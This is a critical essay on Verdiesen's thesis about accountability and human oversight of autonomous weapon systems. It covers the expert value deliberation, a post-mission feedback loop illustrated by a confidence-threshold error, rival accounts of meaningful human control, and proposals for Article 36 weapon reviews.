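The simulation skipped the first step of the interpretation stage, finding out what people value. Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) tried to fill this gap with a value deliberation, reported in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, which *AI and Ethics* published online in September 2022 and in its 2023 volume. The method comes from K. Pigmans's 2020 doctoral thesis at Delft and rests on the idea that people who disagree about solutions may understand each other better if they discuss the values behind them.

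Verdiesen invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons, and 14 took part in two online sessions. Two sets of answers were unusable because one participant had not filled in the first questionnaire in time and another had finished the second before the discussion. Of the remaining twelve, four were researchers, three worked at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, two were policymakers, two came from industry and one came from a non-governmental organisation.

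In the scenario, an autonomous weapon system with air-to-ground missiles protects soldiers clearing improvised bombs from a road. The system detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. Three days before the session, participants received six options, wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each, and ranked them from most to least acceptable. During the session, they marked the values relevant to each option, discussed them and ranked the options again.

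| Option | What the weapon recognises | What it does | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Warns the soldiers and does nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| B | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| C | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | The faces of three people aiming weapons, identified with 99% confidence as members of an opposing group | Attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
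| E | The same as in D | Informs the commander and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| F | "None of the options is acceptable" | – | 6 | 6 |

The most informative result is that both times, the group preferred the options in which the weapon warns or asks permission to those in which it attacks by itself. Only C and D describe an autonomous weapon under the definition that Verdiesen adopted, because in the others a person decides on the attack. The experts therefore ranked the weapons that the thesis is about below every alternative except F. The last place of F suggests that few of them rejected everything, but it does not show that they accepted C or D, because someone who accepts only a warning also has reason to rank F last.

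Pigmans's method lets participants formulate the options themselves, whereas Verdiesen wrote them in advance. Verdiesen and Dignum admit that this kept participants from adding others. One obvious omission is a weapon that attacks unless a person cancels the attack in time.

### Did the discussion change anyone's mind?

Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. Their evidence is that C and D, which were next to each other in the first ranking, swapped places in the second.

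A very small change can produce such a swap. The authors combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place on each participant's list and adds them up. Here the lowest total is best. If C leads D by one point and one participant who ranked C directly above D switches them, C gains a point and D loses one, which puts D ahead in the group ranking.

At least one person must have changed their ranking, because the totals changed. It is much less clear that the discussion was the cause, because no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion in between. Most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to, and the authors infer from this that some changed it "unconsciously". It is just as likely that some people did not remember exactly how they had ordered the less acceptable options a few days earlier. The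 best evidence for the authors' view is one participant's statement that the discussion had changed how she read the options.

The questionnaire may also have affected the result. In the appendix version, the ranking question lists the options in the order A, B, E, D, C, F, numbered from 1 to 6, which is the same order as the second ranking. If participants saw the list this way, anyone who left it unchanged would have pulled the group towards that order. Both questionnaires contain the same list, so it does not explain the swap by itself, but people may pay less attention to a list the second time. The survey software may instead have shuffled the options on the screen. The authors do not discuss this possible effect.

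In her conclusions, Verdiesen goes further and writes that discussion changes people's perception of *values*. The study did not measure this, because participants marked the relevant values only once, before the discussion. Personal codes linked each participant's two questionnaires, so counting who changed which answers would at least show how many people's changes produced the swap.

### What the experts said

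Participants highlighted eight values from a list of sixteen: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. Accountability had been missing from the earlier survey, so its selection here somewhat supports the focus of the thesis. Human dignity, which was presented as common ground in the paper on that survey, was on the list but not among the eight. Trust was not among the eight either, although Verdiesen and Dignum conclude from the discussion that trust in the weapon's decision-making is "crucial".

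Participants also named values missing from the list, including distinction, necessity and precaution. These are basic principles of the law of armed conflict, and a list for judging an attack should have included them.

The most useful disagreement was over the 99% confidence in options D and E. A computer vision expert considered the figure too uncertain and thought it made the system harder to understand. Military participants without that expertise saw it as a sign that the system was more reliable. The figure is ambiguous. If it applies to each of the three faces separately, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three identifications are correct is only about 97%. A program's confidence score may also differ from how often it is right.

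This disagreement may explain why C and D changed places, since they differ in the facial identification. Discussing it could well have changed somebody's mind. But if the experts were divided over whether it was an improvement, the two options may also have been nearly tied from the start. The exchange suggests that the interpretation stage of the Glass Box framework should include technical experts, because a group without them could make 99% confidence a requirement and mistakenly believe that it had ensured reliability.

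Verdiesen defends her small sample with the concept of information power, the idea that a qualitative study needs fewer participants when each holds more relevant information. Her aim was narrow, her participants were experts, she had enough theory to build on, the discussion was good and there was only one scenario. This is a reasonable defence of the discussion, where a few well-informed people were enough to expose the problem with the 99%. It does not support the claim that deliberation changes rankings, because testing that claim requires a comparison group, however expert the participants are.

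Verdiesen held no further sessions because, in her view, laypeople would not add qualitative data. Yet she and Dignum concede that non-experts might well rank the options differently and choose other values. Those non-experts would include people who live along such a road. To further validate the results, Verdiesen sent them to four outside experts, and the two who replied said they could use them in their work. Their replies are encouraging but provide little evidence that the findings are correct.

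### The missing step from values to norms

Verdiesen and colleagues published the simulation while they were still setting up the expert panel. The thesis presents the deliberation first, as if the norms tested in the simulation were based on values the experts had named, but it keeps the same three norms about where the drone may fly as the earlier publication.

Some of the experts' values would have been easy to add to the model. For accountability, it could require the name of the person who approved the mission. For predictability, it could limit how far the drone may stray from its path. Proportionality is much harder, because somebody has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and coordinates are not enough to make that judgment. Explainability is also difficult, because the framework deliberately leaves out how the machine reaches its decisions.

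Verdiesen admits in her conclusions that she did not translate the values from the deliberation into observable norms for the simulation. She is convinced that this is possible in theory and in practice, but writes that research is still needed to determine to what extent.

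## What the finished thesis added and what it asks of armed forces (2024–2026)

If reviewers find after a mission that a weapon or its operators broke a norm, Verdiesen wants that finding to shape the norms and technical requirements for the next mission. She outlined this feedback loop in the 2021 article on surveillance drones. She repeated the idea in a one-page conference abstract, *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2022), but left closing the loop to future work. The thesis fills in the details with a five-part scheme absent from the abstract.

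### A feedback scheme from development aid

Verdiesen (2024) took the scheme from Gigler and colleagues, who based it on a literature review and World Bank practice and published it in 2014. They designed it for development agencies that want to hear from the people their projects affect. Verdiesen applies its five parts to autonomous weapons as follows.

| Part | Verdiesen's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Lessons from a review reach the values, norms and technical requirements for the next deployment. |
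| People | A political body, a court, an outside audit committee or a supervisory body inside the ministry gives the feedback. An Article 36 review committee monitors it and acts on it. |
| Process | The feedback is information on whether the weapon met the criteria that people set before deployment. |
| Tools | Everyone involved has access to advanced digital systems, so they can use those. |
| Environment | The committees include non-governmental organisations, industry and citizens' groups, and the benefits of taking part balance the costs. |

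Some forums give feedback more often than others. A court acts after a breach of the law, and an auditor acts when someone requests an investigation. A political inquiry usually follows a mission or a serious incident. The ministry's own supervisory body acts when an After Action Review shows that the weapon deviated from its criteria.

Limiting the feedback to compliance keeps the workload manageable, but it conflicts with part of the loop's purpose, which is to revise the values and norms themselves. If reviewers report only that the weapon complied, faulty criteria stay in force for the next mission.

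Verdiesen also leaves out the people Gigler and colleagues designed the scheme for. In development aid, these are the people who live with a project's results, and their nearest equivalent here is the people who live where the weapon flies. She excludes the public because it lacks a forum's formal powers, but people can give feedback without having the power to punish. A villager who saw a strike may know who was in a car that was hit, and this may be the only evidence that does not come from the armed forces.

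### One person below the threshold

To try out the loop, Verdiesen returns to option D of the value deliberation, in which a weapon recognises the faces of three armed people with 99% confidence and attacks on its own. She imagines what happens after the strike:

1. The ministry's After Action Review examines the battle damage assessment and finds that the weapon had identified two of the people with 100% confidence but the third with only 97%.
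2. An outside audit committee investigates the technical requirements and finds the cause. The system applied the 99% threshold to the average of the group, which was exactly 99%, and not to each person.
3. Somebody corrects the requirement and modifies the system. Verdiesen mentions a "change process" and lists the supplier among the stakeholders, but she doesn't name who is responsible for the correction.
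4. An Article 36 committee reviews the modified weapon before the armed forces deploy it again.

The error is more dangerous in larger groups. If everyone else in a group of *n* people scores 100%, one person can score as low as 100 − *n* per cent without bringing the average below 99%. This limit is 97% for three people, as in the example, but 80% for twenty, so the weapon could attack someone it had identified with much less confidence than its operators believed they had required.

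The example also shows why automatic checks are not enough. The weapon met its technical requirement, so a program checking its behaviour against that requirement would have reported success. Somebody had to look at the individual scores and realise that the requirement was wrong. The auditors then had to find out how the system combined those scores, which meant examining its internal workings more closely than the Glass Box framework is supposed to.

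The example is less convincing on accountability, because nobody has to explain who chose the average or who approved it. Verdiesen doesn't say whether the third person belonged to the opposing group, although the answer could decide whether the case should go to a court. The loop provides a way to repair the weapon, but it doesn't settle who must answer for what the weapon has done, which is the question Verdiesen started with.

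The committee's role is unclear too. Verdiesen gives it the task of monitoring, responding to and acting on the feedback, yet in the example the committee becomes involved only after someone has modified the system. It can reject a bad correction, but nobody is responsible for making sure a correction is made.

Interviews with Dutch military personnel suggest where the loop could fail. One of Schipper's respondents said that there is always an after-action report but not always a battle damage assessment. In the example, the reviewers found the 97% in the battle damage assessment. The data may also be lost if the weapon destroys itself in the attack, so respondents suggested sending a second drone to observe. If prosecutors open a criminal investigation, the ministry must halt its own inquiry, so the loop could stall in the most serious cases unless the prosecutors pass on what they learn.

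Correcting the software could be slow as well. Only COMMIT, the ministry's procurement organisation, may negotiate directly with manufacturers. Schipper argues that this can delay feedback from a system's users to its developers.

Verdiesen concludes that the five-part scheme "can be applied" to autonomous weapons, but adds that future work should validate it. An invented case can show that the parts fit together, but not that a ministry would find the error or act on it.

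### Do other theories leave out governance?

In her final chapter, Verdiesen compares her framework with three attempts to make meaningful human control practical. She argues that all three focus on the interaction between people and machines, so they belong in her socio-technical layer and ignore the governance layer. In her view, they offer no new insights for human oversight. The three texts do not support this assessment, though part of her criticism is valid.

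Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, assign three roles to the people who control a weapon. They must prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, remain open to criminal responsibility, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions about life and death. How much control this takes depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and its abilities. The article distinguishes five levels:

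1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a human supervisor can abort the attack.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and a weapon may operate with less control only if states have agreed on an exception. For example, states might accept level 4 for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles.

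Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, address governance as much as operators. They suggest what a treaty should contain, including transparency duties and verification procedures. A state that wanted an exception would have to notify the others and justify it. Verdiesen describes the roles and levels, but not what a treaty should contain.

She also does not address a more basic disagreement with Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would forbid most uses of the weapons whose oversight she studies. Under her definition, nobody can stop an autonomous weapon's attack, which puts such weapons at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider that level incompatible with meaningful human control, except where limits on space and time are so tight that the targeting decision is still clearly a human one.

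Umbrello's *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (2021) fits her description even less well. He criticises the debate for concentrating on the individual operator and the weapon. He describes a case from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot drops a GPS-guided bomb on a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Other people have already chosen the target, estimated the collateral damage and recommended the munition. The pilot flies to the release area and authorises the release, but can't see enough to reassess those decisions.

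Umbrello concludes that control over such an attack lies largely with the military as an organisation. He calls this the operational level and combines it with a design level, where engineers make the weapon responsive to the reasons of the people responsible for it. He also extends control at the design level to policymakers, organisations and states. Verdiesen mentions his "larger distributed network of decision-making" in her summary, so it is odd that she places his account in the layer for people and machines.

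Umbrello's work contains a precedent for Verdiesen's feedback loop. His doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), draws on a paper he wrote with Ibo van de Poel. They extend Value-Sensitive Design to the whole life of an AI system, so that people can monitor its unintended effects on values and redesign it if necessary. Their example, however, is a contact-tracing app rather than a weapon.

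The third account comes largely from Verdiesen's own university. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties for systems in which people and AI work together:

- The system has explicit moral as well as technical limits on where and how it may operate, and the AI stays within them.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
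- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Anyone can trace the system's actions to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility.

They illustrate these properties with automated cars and AI-based hiring. Their work concentrates on design, but they count institutional practices as part of meaningful human control. They write that oversight procedures and policy help determine what people are able and authorised to do. They also want organisations to log every relevant human decision on design, use and policy.

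The part of Verdiesen's objection that remains is that an institution can take part in control without answering to anyone. Umbrello spreads control over planners, commanders and states, but describes no body that could question them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the links between human decisions and machine actions to be "inspectable", but don't say who would inspect them. They acknowledge that people with meaningful control can still deliberately use a system unethically, which is a good reason to have a separate body that can question them. Amoroso and Tamburrini come closest to providing one, because the treaty they propose would make states justify to each other any exceptions.

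The best answer to Verdiesen is that a forum also needs these theories to know whom to question and what it can fairly expect of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability. A forum should therefore not blame an operator who could not stop an attack, but should turn to the people who approved the weapon, set its criteria and ordered the launch. This is a useful insight for human oversight, although Verdiesen dismisses their account as offering none.

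### More and better weapon reviews

Verdiesen's most specific recommendation is an international standard for Article 36 reviews, which states carry out when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. At least nine countries have a review procedure, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but they organise it and interpret their obligations differently. In the Netherlands, a working group of an advisory commission does the review. The United States has a separate approval process for autonomous weapons, led by a senior review committee.

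Verdiesen wants a standard process and more frequent reviews of autonomous weapons, and she wants states to share their best practices. The standard would ensure that lessons from one deployment carry over to the next. She leaves the frequency of the reviews to whoever designs the standard.

The standard should probably tie new reviews to events rather than a fixed interval, because software can change the day after a review, while an unchanged weapon may need no new review for years. Schipper found that the Dutch army had no formal triggers for another review when developers update a model, its input data change, or someone uses the system outside its intended conditions. Those three events would be a better starting point, and a finding such as the 97% score should also trigger a review.

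A common procedure may not be enough because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, legal criteria can differ between states, and a single state can change its own. The US policy on autonomous weapons, for instance, allowed senior officials to override its restrictions. They argue that sharing best practices can hardly prevent such fragmentation without a common legal framework. Two states could follow Verdiesen's standard process exactly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Her proposal would be stronger if it also covered the criteria for approval.

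Their article also describes a real case that resembles her loop. An earlier version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, within an area that an operator had chosen. The air force considered this incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan and had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser. The rules for a mission thus led to a change in the weapon that gave people more control over the attack, which shows that improving oversight can include modifying the weapon.

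Article 36 reviews raise a further problem for the thesis, which is access to the weapon's software. A legal expert told Schipper that it was still an open question which parts of the software reviewers need to see. Another respondent said that the armed forces would not buy or use a weapon if its makers could not clearly demonstrate explainability or traceability. The Glass Box framework does not examine a system's internal workings, but the committee at the end of Verdiesen's loop may well have to.

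The other problem is independence. According to Schipper, the ministry's own lawyers make the final legal assessment of a new weapon in the Netherlands, although other experts contribute. Verdiesen wants committees that assess weapons to have a wide range of members, including some from non-governmental organisations. This would help if those members had access to the evidence and could publish their objections. Otherwise, the same ministry would be responsible for finding a fault in its weapon, arranging the correction and approving the result.

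### What the recommendations leave out

The thesis ends with three policy recommendations, which Verdiesen presents as collected from the rest of the work. Besides the standard for weapon reviews, she suggests that armed forces may have to reform how they control weapons. Personnel may need training to deploy autonomous weapons responsibly. Military engineering may need design methods such as Value-Sensitive Design, and new institutions may be necessary. She doesn't specify what the institutions would do, who would run them or what powers they would have.

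In the remaining recommendation, Verdiesen proposes using value deliberation for civilian policy, such as redeveloping a local park or reducing nitrogen emissions. This is a sensible use, since the method came from research on public participation, but the recommendation is a strange one to find among three conclusions on autonomous weapons.

Verdiesen's recommendations mention neither the independent monitor nor the gap in block 2 that it would fill, although she calls filling that gap "crucial" in her section on future work. She may have thought it too early to recommend an institution that nobody had designed or tested, but she could have asked governments to develop one and try it out.

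The list also doesn't cover mission mandates. For lessons to reach the governance layer, as the feedback loop requires, Dutch evaluators need a way to raise them in the international negotiations over the next mandate. A weapons review committee can't do this, because the mission set by a mandate can be unsuitable even when the weapon is lawful.

### The response since 2024

When she defended the thesis, Verdiesen told TU Delft that her structure "assigns responsibility" for a weapon's actions by identifying a supervisor. In the thesis, she writes more cautiously that this "might be possible". The caution is justified because naming a supervisor does not give that person power over the weapon. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against using people as scapegoats for systems they cannot influence, and a supervisor who can only watch an attack would be in that position.

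The ministry welcomed the thesis, but this did not mean it had adopted the proposals. In August 2025, Schipper still described the framework as having no use cases in practical military settings. Dutch policy on autonomous weapons was also unfinished then. One of Schipper's respondents expected the policy to set out the legal and ethical requirements a system must meet.

Unlike the thesis, Schipper's study provides evidence about ongoing control that does not depend on how the weapon is defined. Under its broader definition, people may still be able to intervene, but the study found that their authority to do so can be nominal when time is short or communications are poor. Operators who can't see how uncertain the system is may simply approve what it proposes. This supports Verdiesen's concern about the middle of her grid, and it applies whether or not a weapon has an off switch.

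International discussion has continued to centre on control. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), meaningful human control gained significant support among states that submitted views for a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General. The United States objected that a focus on control would obscure the real difficulties. Verdiesen wants oversight in addition to control, but governments that prefer to avoid a duty of control could misuse her argument by offering to review attacks afterwards instead of keeping the power to prevent them.

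Elliot Winter wrote in JURIST that, by July 2026, the dominant view among states, international organisations, campaigners and commentators appeared to be that people must keep supervising these weapons. Winter favours supervision throughout an operation, with the ability to intervene, partly because AI systems can have racial and gender biases. In Verdiesen's example, applying the 99% threshold to each person separately would correct the average but leave such a bias in place if the program recognised one group's faces less reliably than its confidence scores indicate.
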